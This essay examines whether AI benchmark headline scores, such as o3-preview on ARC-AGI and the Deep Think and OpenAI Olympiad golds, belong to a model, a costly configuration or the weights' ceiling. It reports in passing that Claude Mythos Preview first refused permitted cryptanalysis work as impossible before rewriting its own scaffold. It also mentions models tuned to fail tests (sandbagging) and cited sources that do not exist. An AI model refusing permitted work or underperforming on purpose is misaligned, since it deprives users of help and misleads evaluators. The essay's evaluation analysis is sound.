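Google said in July that it would give a version of the model to trusted testers before rolling it out to subscribers of its Ultra plan. The rollout came on 1 August. Google's Logan Kilpatrick first announced that the model "that won the IMO Gold Medal" was available in the Gemini app (Willison, 2025). He then posted a correction saying that subscribers were getting a faster variation optimised for daily use.

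The Gemini plan that included Deep Think cost $250 a month and allowed a fixed number of Deep Think prompts per day, according to *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Willison, 2025). The version of Deep Think that won gold took hours to work through a hard problem. Google shared it with a small group of mathematicians and academics and asked for their feedback.

Google DeepMind's model card reports that the released version of Deep Think scored 60.7% on the 2025 Olympiad, or about 25.5 of 42 points. This is within the bronze range of 19 to 27 and 9.5 points short of gold. The card labels the result pass@1, meaning that Google graded a single answer from the app to each problem. But Deep Think explores several solutions internally before it replies, so each answer can draw on more than one attempt. The card compares this score with scores for other models, including OpenAI's o3, from an outside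 evaluation that used the best of 32 attempts. Both kinds of result involve parallel compute, and the card doesn't show which used more.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues tested both versions of Deep Think on Google's own problem sets. Human experts graded the proofs, and an automatic grader checked the short answers. With the Olympiad scores added, the comparison is:

| Test | Gold Deep Think | Released Deep Think |
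|---|---|---|
| 2025 Olympiad (6 problems) | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Advanced proofs (30 problems) | 65.7% | 37.6% |
| Of these: newly written (18) | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Of these: altered from the 2024 Olympiad (6) | 76.2% | 40.5% |
| Of these: 2025 US Olympiad (6) | 69.0% | 52.4% |
| Basic proofs (30 problems) | 89.0% | 83.8% |
| Short answers (400 problems) | 80.0% | 71.8% |

The gold and released versions scored similarly on the basic proofs, where there was little room to improve, but very differently on the advanced ones. Thirty problems are too few to measure that gap precisely, but the gold version scored higher in every row, and almost twice as high on the newly written problems. On the short-answer problems, most of its lead came from combinatorics, where it scored 69% against the released version's 49%. The two were nearly equal in number theory, at 78% and 77%.

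These results show that subscribers received a weaker system, but not why. Google said that the released version was faster, and the February 2026 graph shows that the gold version itself scored lower with less compute, so a smaller compute budget could explain some or all of the gap. Google may also have changed the weights when it optimised the model for daily use. The model card describes the same kind of reinforcement learning and the same corpus for the released version as Google had described for the gold one, so the two are closely related, but their weights may not have been identical.

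In February 2026, Google announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that the version of Deep Think then available to subscribers had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Google averaged four runs and had independent experts check the answers against reference solutions, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026). The model was newer, and the problems and their solutions had been public for about seven months, so the result is not evidence of what the July 2025 model could do with the compute available to subscribers.

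### Epoch AI's test of the released version

Google commissioned Epoch AI to test the released version, and Epoch AI kept editorial control over what it published. Google did not yet offer the model through a programming interface, so four evaluators typed problems into the Gemini app over several days. Epoch AI therefore tested a somewhat different configuration from the one in Google's own comparison, because the app let Deep Think run code and search the web, while Google's comparison used no tools.

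Deep Think set records on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of 350 difficult problems with short answers. It solved 29% of the problems in the three lower tiers and 10% of the research-level problems in the hardest tier. Epoch AI attributed these results mainly to better background knowledge and more accurate calculation. Two mathematicians who tried the model on their own work found it a useful assistant. However, in six of the eight cases one of them tried, it cited sources that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result.

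The released version of Deep Think did worse on Olympiad proofs than the medal-winning version might suggest. Epoch AI gave it two of the harder problems from the 2024 contest, ten times each, and it never solved either. In one, the task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a snail can cross a grid of hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of the ten tries, but each time its argument was completely wrong. Grading only the final answers would have given it 40%. In the other problem, about an unusual class of functions, it found the right value once but failed to prove it.

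Both problems had been public before the model's training data ended, which should have made them easier. But ten failures don't prove that the model can't solve a problem, since a model that solved it a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one of every 18 such tests.

The gold version seems to have done better on similar problems. It scored 76.2%, or 32 of 42 points, on Google's altered versions of the six 2024 problems. The four problems that Epoch AI did not use can account for at most 28 points, so at least 4 must have come from the altered forms of the two that the released version failed to solve.

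### How hard the five solved problems were

Before the contest, Epoch AI warned that medals are a "fickle metric", because problems that are hard for people may not be hard for AI. Afterwards, it concluded that the 2025 contest was an especially poor test of new abilities.

Epoch AI's main evidence is a difficulty scale maintained by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, all in the easy-to-medium range. He rated problem 6 at 50, a level he calls "brutal" and had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. The contest therefore had no problems between a level that AI systems had largely reached and one far beyond it. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Google had reported in May 2025 that an earlier Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US Olympiad. Epoch AI also saw no sign of a new ability in the five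 solutions. On problem 3, the hardest of the five, both systems used the same straightforward approach that people use.

Problem 1 fits this account less well. Chen rated it the easiest, and a person can solve it with one geometric observation, but no public model solved it when the testing site MathArena ran them on the contest. The gold systems proved the key step with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI guessed that finding this longer route just took more thinking time. Ratings of human difficulty miss part of what makes a problem hard for a model, as Epoch AI had warned, so the gold systems' advance may have been larger than the ratings imply.

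Epoch AI did find the systems' reliability impressive. Each system could submit only one proof per problem, with no automatic check to catch mistakes, and all five were correct. A system that solves each problem 90% of the time will get all five right in only 59% of contests. To get all five right in 90% of contests, it must solve each problem about 98% of the time.

The released version shows how much can depend on this. If its 25.5 points all came from the first five problems, it earned 73% of the points available on them. At best, if it solved each problem completely in 73% of tries and earned nothing otherwise, it would get all five right only about one time in five. With the same weights, if it could make four attempts at each problem and always recognise a correct proof, it would get all five right 97% of the time.

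A perfect judge of proofs and an equal chance on every problem are both generous assumptions. If the model solved one of the five only 10% of the time, four attempts would raise its chance on that problem to just 34%, and the system would need dozens of attempts to become reliable. Moving from bronze to gold could therefore have taken a few parallel attempts per problem or a great many. Google reported only an overall score for the released version, not a score for each problem, so its result doesn't show which was the case.

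## The view that the score describes the model people can use

Taken literally, this view is false for both o3 and Deep Think. Customers who bought o3 in April 2025 got a different model with lower scores, and the Deep Think that subscribers got that August reached only bronze level in Google's evaluation. A more defensible version is that a headline score describes what customers will soon be able to buy at a price they can afford. That claim can be checked against release dates and prices.

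### Effort settings, general methods and falling prices

OpenAI presented o3 as one model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its senior vice president of research, Mark Chen, announced the ARC-AGI results together with ARC Prize, and both scores appeared under the name "o3". If compute is only a setting, 75.7% and 87.5% are two scores for the same product. Companies now often sell reasoning models this way. With GPT‑5.2, OpenAI added a fifth level of reasoning effort, "xhigh", which developers can choose (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). ARC Prize often tests a model at several levels and lists the results under one name. Its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) lists that model at 84% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort, 87% at high and 89% at maximum, and few people would call these three different models.

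The methods behind the headline results were also general, according to the people who used them. Alexander Wei, in posts that Willison quotes, credited OpenAI's Olympiad gold to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more inference compute, rather than "narrow, task-specific methodology". Noam Brown likewise said that the team had not built the model for the Olympiad. A company can put a general method into its next product, but a system that needs experts to translate each problem into a formal language, as Google's 2024 Olympiad entry did, is much harder to sell.

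Scaffolds may follow the same path. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) expect AI companies to build general versions of them into their own services, so that customers would benefit without writing extra code.

The third argument is about price. In December 2024, people could still solve the puzzles far more cheaply than o3-preview, but François Chollet expected performance relative to cost to improve dramatically over "the next few months and years". He advised readers to "plan for these capabilities to become competitive with human work" fairly soon.

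### How long ARC-AGI-1 took

For most of 2025, no model on sale came close to either o3-preview score. In ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison, *Which AI reasoning model is best*, the best of these models was the released o3 at high effort, with 60.8%.

That changed late in 2025. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), records 75% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro at $0.493 per task. That score is less than one task below o3-preview's 75.7%, and 14 points above the released o3's at almost the same price. The post also gives 87.5% for Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview, the same as o3-preview's higher score, but offers only a guess at the cost.

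OpenAI began selling GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, just under a year after it announced o3. The model scored 90.5% at xhigh effort. In a post that Willison reproduces, ARC Prize verified the score and put the cost at $11.64 per task. The cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 86.2% at the same setting, so customers could also use a cheaper model that clearly beat o3-preview's 75.7%.

| Date | Model and setting | On sale? | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
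|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | No | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | No | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Mid-2025 | Released o3, high effort | Yes | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, xhigh effort | Yes | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, maximum effort | Yes | 89.0% | $0.02 |

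The o3-preview costs in the table are estimates based on $80 per million tokens. The costs for the commercially available models are more certain because ARC Prize calculates them from published retail prices.

Chollet's comparison with human pay gives a second way to date the change. GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice the $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people. Gemini 3 Pro cost a tenth of the human rate but solved only three-quarters of the tasks. By the end of July 2026 at the latest, a model that beat o3-preview's higher score cost two cents per task, or 1/250 of the human rate. At that price, the 100 puzzles that would have cost $456,000 with o3-preview cost about $2.

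By late 2026, a score of 87.5% was common. Thirty of the 37 models with an ARC-AGI-1 score in ARC Prize's list of results from June to November scored at least that high. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, has only 27 billion weights, judging by its name. Ten models tied for the top score of 98.5%, which is close to the 97% and 98% scored by the two people who had tried the test's original private tasks.

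Extra effort had also stopped raising scores much for the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% at both high and maximum effort.

### What became cheaper

OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Pro reduced "the cost of achieving that performance" by roughly 390 times. The prices show that the 1,024-sample run itself had not become cheap, although OpenAI's wording could suggest that it had.

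GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens, so $11.64 pays for at most about 69,000 of them. o3-preview's larger configuration used 57 million tokens per task, at $80 per million. The number of billed tokens therefore fell about 820-fold while the price per token roughly doubled, which accounts for the 390-fold drop in cost. o3-preview's 1,024 samples averaged about 56,000 tokens each, so GPT-5.2 Pro's entire billed output on a puzzle was at most a little longer than one sample.

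Billed tokens may understate the computation. GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much per token as ordinary GPT-5.2, and SemiAnalysis reported that an earlier Pro model, o1 pro, chose among several parallel answers. If GPT-5.2 Pro does the same and OpenAI charges for only one of the answers, the higher price would cover the rest. But a dozen hidden attempts would still be far fewer than o3-preview's 1,024, and GPT-5.2 Thinking came within two points of o3-preview's higher score at the ordinary price.

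Cheaper tokens alone would not have made o3-preview's larger configuration affordable for most customers. Even at ordinary GPT-5.2's price of $14 per million tokens, its 57 million tokens would cost about $800 per puzzle. Chollet was right to advise planning for falling costs, but most of the saving came from a model that needed far less computation to find the answer, not from a discount on running 1,024 samples.

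ARC-AGI-2, the test's harder second edition, had a similar history over a shorter period. In the last quarter of 2025, Chollet and colleagues verified a scaffold from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% in December, and ARC Prize's standard tests don't use such a scaffold. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 reached 61.4% at $0.04 per task.

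### The Olympiad record

Google's subscribers waited about seven months, until February 2026, for a version of Deep Think that reached gold level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes Google's announcement that Ultra subscribers could use the new version in the Gemini app. Only selected researchers, engineers and companies had API access. Most customers therefore paid a monthly fee rather than a price per token, so the cost of a gold-level set of proofs can't be compared with the ARC-AGI figures.

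The record has no equivalent date for OpenAI's gold. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, it reported perfect or near-perfect scores on two other mathematics contests, the AIME and the HMMT, but no score on Olympiad proofs. High marks for final answers are weak evidence about proofs, as the released Deep Think's attempts at the snail problem showed.

Later models did much better on hard mathematics problems with short answers. On the research-level tier of FrontierMath, the released Deep Think had solved 10% of the problems in Epoch AI's test, and GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 14.6% in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for a model the company was rolling out to customers in 2026. A model this strong could very likely match the 2025 gold, but its FrontierMath score doesn't establish when OpenAI's customers first had a model that could.

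In July 2026, Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Google and OpenAI had each missed one problem the year before. It is not clear that either Chinese system was on sale at the time. Unless customers could buy the same systems at the same settings, these scores raise the question of delay again.

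### A public model in the 2025 programming final

A public model was part of one headline result from the start, at the September 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading programming competition for university teams. OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. Google's entry solved 10, including one that no human team solved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

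OpenAI's entry combined GPT-5, which was already available to customers, with an experimental reasoning model that was not. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that both models wrote candidate solutions and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. OpenAI credited GPT-5 with correct solutions to 11 of the problems and the experimental model with the last and hardest one. The first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions.

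This is the best case for the view that a headline score describes a product people can use, because customers already had GPT-5, which wrote 11 of the 12 solutions. They did not have the model that selected those solutions. How much the selector mattered depends on how many candidates GPT-5 wrote. Suppose GPT-5 solved each of the 11 problems in half its attempts. A customer who asked once per problem would get five or six right on average. With ten candidates per problem and a perfect selector, the system would almost always get all 11. Rohaninejad said that OpenAI had used "no bespoke test-time harness", which is evidence against an elaborate scaffold, but the entry still used more than GPT-5 alone because one model chose from two models' solutions.

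Solving the hardest problem also depended on feedback from the contest's judges, who run each submitted program and report whether it passes. This let the entry keep trying after eight failures. A customer with a new programming problem would have to supply tests good enough to replace that feedback.

Google's configuration was less like an ordinary chat with its model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the version of Deep Think in the contest used several agents that proposed solutions, ran and tested their code in a terminal, and then revised it.

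### Old problems and newer models

The ICPC problems were new, so GPT-5 and the experimental model used with it could not have trained on them. Later models that match an old score, such as the newer Deep Think on the 2025 Olympiad, may have seen the problems in training.

The ARC-AGI-1 tasks have had more time to leak. ARC Prize forbids the companies whose models it tests from keeping the semi-private tasks, but acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time". It therefore monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the gap narrows, models may have become familiar with the semi-private tasks too.

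Models may also gain an advantage without having seen a particular puzzle. Chollet and colleagues argue that current models' reasoning depends on their knowledge of a domain, and that this creates new forms of benchmark contamination. Four major AI companies reported ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025, so each had a reason to improve on this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* similarly criticizes systems tuned to the test.

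Results on ARC-AGI-2 suggest that leaked tasks explain only part of the progress. In December 2024, Chollet expected that o3 might score under 30% on it even with high compute. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%. A model could not reach that score just by memorizing the answers to ARC-AGI-1, though practice with the format would help on both editions.

### A forecast about later models

The most serious objection, which holds even if no test problem ever leaked, is that GPT-5.2 Pro and o3-preview are different models with different weights. GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% shows that OpenAI could sell a model with a higher ARC-AGI-1 score than o3-preview within a year. It gives no new information about o3-preview itself, including whether OpenAI could ever have sold it at a reasonable price.

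This objection refutes the claim that the score describes a product, but not the forecast that companies will soon sell a model that does as well. That forecast has a good record so far. The delay was about a year for ARC-AGI-1, about seven months for Google's Olympiad gold, and zero for most of the work in OpenAI's ICPC entry. But these are only a few cases, all from tests that AI companies were competing to master, and the delay could be much longer on work that attracts less attention. Chollet's original timeline of "months and years" was also vague enough to be hard to prove wrong.

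A system that matches an earlier system's score may not match its other abilities. When ARC Prize announced o3's results, it noted that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its own competition could already score 81% on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. That was higher than o3-preview's 6-sample score, though on a different set of tasks. It doesn't follow that the ensemble could replace o3-preview for other work.

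How useful the forecast is depends on the date of the decision. A company planning in January 2025 for a product in late 2026 would have been wise to assume that it could buy o3-preview's level of puzzle-solving cheaply. A company that bought the released o3 in April 2025 because of the 75.7% score would have got a model that scored 53% at medium effort.

Even for models already on sale, customers need to know the settings behind a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested Astra on the third edition of the test, a set of small interactive games. With ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With software that used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% at high effort, and that run cost about $7,000 less than the one that scored 62.7%.

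Most people may not use the settings that produce such scores. Chollet and colleagues cite Altman's figure that about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its "thinking" mode, and they expected the technology available in 2025 to take another five to ten years to spread.

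## The view that the score belongs to a separate, more expensive system

A headline score belongs to the weights and the configuration together if changing any part of the configuration, such as the sampling budget or the selection rule, would have changed the score. On this view, o3-preview with 6 samples and o3-preview with 1,024 samples were two systems with the same weights.

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) proposes describing such a system by its budgets, including how they were split between building and running it, the mechanisms that used them, such as the rule that picked the answer, and the information the system was allowed to have. Google's gold-medal version of Deep Think differed from an ordinary chatbot in all three respects, with hours of computation for each session, a method for combining drafts, and general hints about Olympiad problems.

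There is little published evidence on how much each part of the headline systems mattered. ARC Prize found that a larger sampling budget raised o3-preview's score by 11.8 points. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that increasing the Olympiad model's thinking time to hours produced "surprising gains" on an internal test, but she gave no figures. Neither Google nor OpenAI published an Olympiad score for its system with different prompts or a different selection rule.

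Evidence about prompts and scaffolds therefore has to come from other models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results in which only the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Six leading models tested with the standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of one another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent.

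Their argument covers only long tasks with many steps and models of similar ability, so it doesn't directly apply to ARC-AGI-1, where a model reads a puzzle and returns a grid. Some of their results also show a stable difference between models. On a smaller software test, changing the scaffold cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Claude led by 22 points with both scaffolds, so it is reasonable to credit the models with that difference.

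A separate system can cost less. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, software that preserved the model's reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost at all six effort settings. With reasoning effort set to "none", the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% and the cost fell from about $49,800 to about $23,500.

### Tao's altered Olympiads

Terence Tao made a related argument about fairness in July 2025, shortly after the Olympiad. He argued that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help a system gets, and on how its makers report the results. He wrote that people are tempted to treat capability as a "singular quantity", so that a task is either within reach or not.

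Tao illustrated this with the Olympiad's rules. Each country sends six students and a team leader, who is often a professional mathematician but takes no part in the exam. He then imagined seven changes to this format. The table compares them with what the two companies disclosed about their 2025 systems.

| Tao's altered format | Google's gold Deep Think | OpenAI's experimental model |
|---|---|---|
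| Students get several days per question, or months pass for them inside a time machine during the 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours by the clock; total computation unknown | 4.5 hours per session by the clock; total computation unknown |
| The leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient form | No | No |
| Students can use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | Unknown | No |
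| The six students work on one problem together and share partial progress and dead ends | It combined several solutions; whether unfinished drafts shared information is unknown | It had a "multi-agent component"; how the copies interacted is unknown |
| The leader suggests good approaches and steps in when a student is on a bad one | General hints in advance; no reported intervention | Prompts unknown; no reported intervention |
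| Each student gives the leader a solution, and the leader submits only the best | Selection rule unknown | Selection rule unknown |
| If no solution is good enough, the leader silently withdraws the team | Google joined the official programme; whether it could have withdrawn unnoticed is unknown | Possible, since OpenAI did not join the programme |

Tao argued that students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these formats. A simple calculation supports his claim. Suppose a student solves each of the first five problems 60% of the time, never solves the sixth and gets no partial credit. That student would reach the 2025 bronze cut-off in about two contests out of three, but would solve all five problems in only one out of 13. If six such students pooled their work, they would solve all five in 98% of contests, assuming their successes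 were independent and they could always recognise a correct proof.

The time machine is a fair description of even a single copy of a model. At o3-preview's estimated speed, a 4.5-hour chain of thought would contain about 800,000 words. A person speaking at 150 words a minute would need about 90 hours to say that much. The comparison is rough because people do much of their thinking without words, and the Olympiad systems may have run at a different speed.

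Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar comparison in an opinion article for Scientific American, likening best-of-n to several students who work independently, then meet to choose the best solution and submit only that one. In Tao's version, the professional mathematician chooses, which would be outside help, whereas the students' judgement of their own proofs is part of the ability being tested. Riehl's version is closer to how the companies described their systems, which produced their answers without a person choosing among drafts. But Riehl was describing a common practice, and neither company has confirmed that it used best-of-n.

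Two other entries that year came closer to Tao's first three formats. Harmonic, a start-up, published computer-checkable proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance solved four. According to Riehl, the problems had to be written in a form these systems could handle, and solving them took days. Harmonic solved as many problems as Google and OpenAI, but its system worked under very different conditions.

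Silent withdrawal is a problem even if every published proof is correct. If five companies each had a 20% chance of gold and announced only successes, the public would have a 67% chance of hearing about at least one gold and would hear about no failures. OpenAI reported its blank answer to problem 6, which counted as zero, so that was not a silent withdrawal. A less clear case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI published a set of mathematical proofs. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

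Tao cautioned against simple comparisons among AI systems, or between AI and students, unless the test was controlled and the competing teams had not chosen the method themselves. He declined to comment on any self-reported competition result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance, and added that he was not referring to any single result. OpenAI's gold does not meet that disclosure condition. Official markers graded Google's entry, so its score was more than self-reported, but they checked only the proofs, so their marks can't show which of Tao's formats Google's system resembled.

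### How ARC Prize separates configurations

In December 2024, ARC Prize listed o3-preview's 6-sample and 1,024-sample results in separate rows, each with its token count and cost. It also announced that efficiency was "now a required metric when reporting performance", because inference compute could vary so much.

ARC Prize does not treat each configuration as a separate model in its charts. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, each chart plots scores against cost per task and connects the points for one model at different reasoning levels, so readers can see that the different scores came from the same model.

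For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation also reports results from its standard software separately from results that use a provider's own features. It says the two kinds of results measure different things. The standard results compare models through the same minimal interface, while the others show how well a model works with the features its provider designed for it.

ARC Prize tested Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, that let the model write and run its own code. Astra built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. Because the people who tried the games had no code interpreter or scratch pad, ARC Prize said these results should be understood as "the combined performance of the model and its tools". By the same reasoning, o3-preview's score of 87.5% was the combined performance of the model and the software that turned 1,024 attempts into an answer.

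### Parallel copies and the missing bare model

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparisons between AI systems. AI systems can run many copies in parallel in the real world, so he considered it fair to count that as part of their ability, just as firing many neurons at once is part of a person's. Mowshowitz also argued that nearly all high-school students would score zero even with most of the help on Tao's list.

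Only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher than the two AI systems, and most people could not have matched those scores with more time. That is a good reason to reject the view that extra compute makes the Olympiad results meaningless. But it doesn't show that the score belongs to the model alone, since many copies working together earned it. It also doesn't show whether a customer can afford to run the copies or has a way to choose among their answers.

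Another reply is that there is no bare model to compare with the system. Even a single chain of thought needs a prompt, a length limit and a rule for when to stop. ARC Prize observed in 2024 that OpenAI could have let developers choose how much computation o1 used, but had instead "hard coded" one amount and hidden the choice. A customer who sent o1 one question and got one answer was therefore also using a particular configuration.

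Testing a model through simpler software does not necessarily give a closer measure of the model itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's generic software discarded GPT‑5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had long conversations summarised instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

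OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score suggested. Still, it trains and sells its models with their earlier reasoning preserved, so the simpler software tested Sol under unusual conditions. ARC Prize also has a sensible reason for keeping that software, which gives every company's model the same interface. Each score measures Sol in a particular configuration rather than Sol alone.

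If every change of configuration creates a new system, however, calling a run a separate system means much less. Raising the released o3's effort setting from low to high changed its ARC-AGI-1 score more than the extra samples changed o3-preview's, yet few customers would say that changing the effort setting gave them a different product. Anyone who holds that o3-preview's 1,024-sample run was a separate system therefore needs a criterion for distinguishing a new system from a new setting.

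### Four possible lines between model and system

One option is to count a score as the model's own if a single call, meaning one request to the supplier, brings back the answer. Another is to require a single context, the continuous text that a model can read while it writes its next token. The line could also depend on whether customers can buy every part of the run at a published price, or on whether one supplier built both the model and the scaffold. Each choice groups the results differently:

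| Line | On the model side | On the system side |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Released o3; released Deep Think; probably o3-preview | GPT-4o with Greenblatt's 2,048 programs; Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold; OpenAI's 2025 programming entry |
| One context | Probably released o3 | o3-preview; Greenblatt's GPT-4o result; OpenAI's programming entry; probably both Olympiad golds and released Deep Think |
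| One price | Released o3; released Deep Think; Greenblatt's and Poetiq's results | o3-preview; both Olympiad golds; OpenAI's programming entry |
| One supplier | o3-preview; both Olympiad golds; OpenAI's programming entry | Greenblatt's and Poetiq's results |

The one-call line is the easiest to apply, but a supplier can change which side a configuration falls on by choosing where the samples are combined. OpenAI's software probably combined o3-preview's samples, so one request could return the result of 1,024 attempts. If ARC Prize had made 1,024 separate requests and counted the votes itself, the same computation would have fallen on the system side. ARC Prize uses something close to this line for its first two tests. It gives a model the task and takes back a grid, without adding an agent scaffold or tools. Its rule doesn't show how many attempts a company makes on its servers.

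Drawing the line at one context separates a long attempt from several attempts, so it matches the difference between serial and parallel compute. This would help a researcher who wants to know what a single chain of reasoning can achieve. But outsiders often can't check whether a result came from one context, and this line probably counts the released Deep Think, an ordinary subscription product, as a system. It also works badly for long tasks. If software summarises a conversation so that the model can continue, the work no longer fits in one context, even though only one copy of the model is working.

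For someone deciding what to buy, the most useful test of whether a score belongs to the model or to a separate system is whether customers could buy the run at a published price. This test assigns both of o3-preview's scores and both Olympiad golds to a separate system, because customers could not buy those runs. The result depends on business decisions, though, and would change if a company put the same weights and configuration on sale. It also doesn't depend on whether the price is reasonable, so a run that costs $30,000 per puzzle would count as the model's if that price were published.

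Drawing the line by supplier helps assign credit. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's higher score with Poetiq's scaffold depended on Poetiq's work as well as Google's. But this line can't separate an ordinary product from an expensive demonstration if the same company made both.

### Two harder cases from 2026

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof crossed nearly all of these lines. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, 23 times as many as o3-preview's larger run used on all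 100 semi-private puzzles. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT‑6 Astra's public price. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

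OpenAI's staff also did much of what Tao's imaginary team leader does. They gave different groups different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to disprove it. After about 100 agents solved a related problem, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. They also replaced the model with a further trained version during the run, so no single set of weights produced the result. Only the one-supplier line would count the proof as the model's work. The proof is no less valid for this, since a computer has checked it, but crediting it to "the model" leaves out much of what produced it.

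The attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, was much smaller. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified it in about 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000 at API rates. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and published research. One researcher supervised them, mostly advising on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Of the two copies that investigated the key idea, one rejected it too early and the other made it work. The run therefore fails the one-call and one-context tests. But its cost could be calculated from token prices, so anyone with access to the model and a similar scaffold could have paid for a comparable attempt.

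In a related project, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on published attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first the model would not work on the problem because it considered any improvement impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a good amount of prompting. The model then rewrote its own scaffold to call for new ideas, and it eventually found a faster attack. Because the model wrote part of the configuration itself, it is hard to treat the configuration as something added from outside.

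## The view that the score shows what the weights can reach

Researchers who study elicitation look for the conditions under which a model performs best. They would credit the attack on weakened AES to Claude Mythos Preview's weights, since the model found it after a researcher encouraged it, without further training. They apply the same reasoning to expensive runs, holding that the weights have a capability if some feasible configuration can get a correct answer from them, whether or not anyone sells that configuration.

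ARC Prize took this view of o3-preview in April 2025, when it called the 1,024-sample score a demonstration of "what the model could do with unrestricted test-time resources". Epoch AI held a looser version of this view about the Olympiad. It had argued in the spring that models such as OpenAI's o3-mini already had much of the raw material for solving hard US Olympiad problems, and it saw Deep Think's later results as "simply realizing this latent potential".

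### Why evaluators look for a ceiling

Safety testers have a practical reason to read scores this way. The research group METR (2024) drafted guidelines for measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on it. Someone who steals the weights could fine-tune them, and users of a popular model will try prompts the testers never thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test. A score from one modest configuration would not reflect any of these possibilities.

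European rules are consistent with this view. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's AI code of practice must test models with methods that match what potential misusers could do. One example in the code is adapting the amount of inference compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute, likens testing a model with a single small token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

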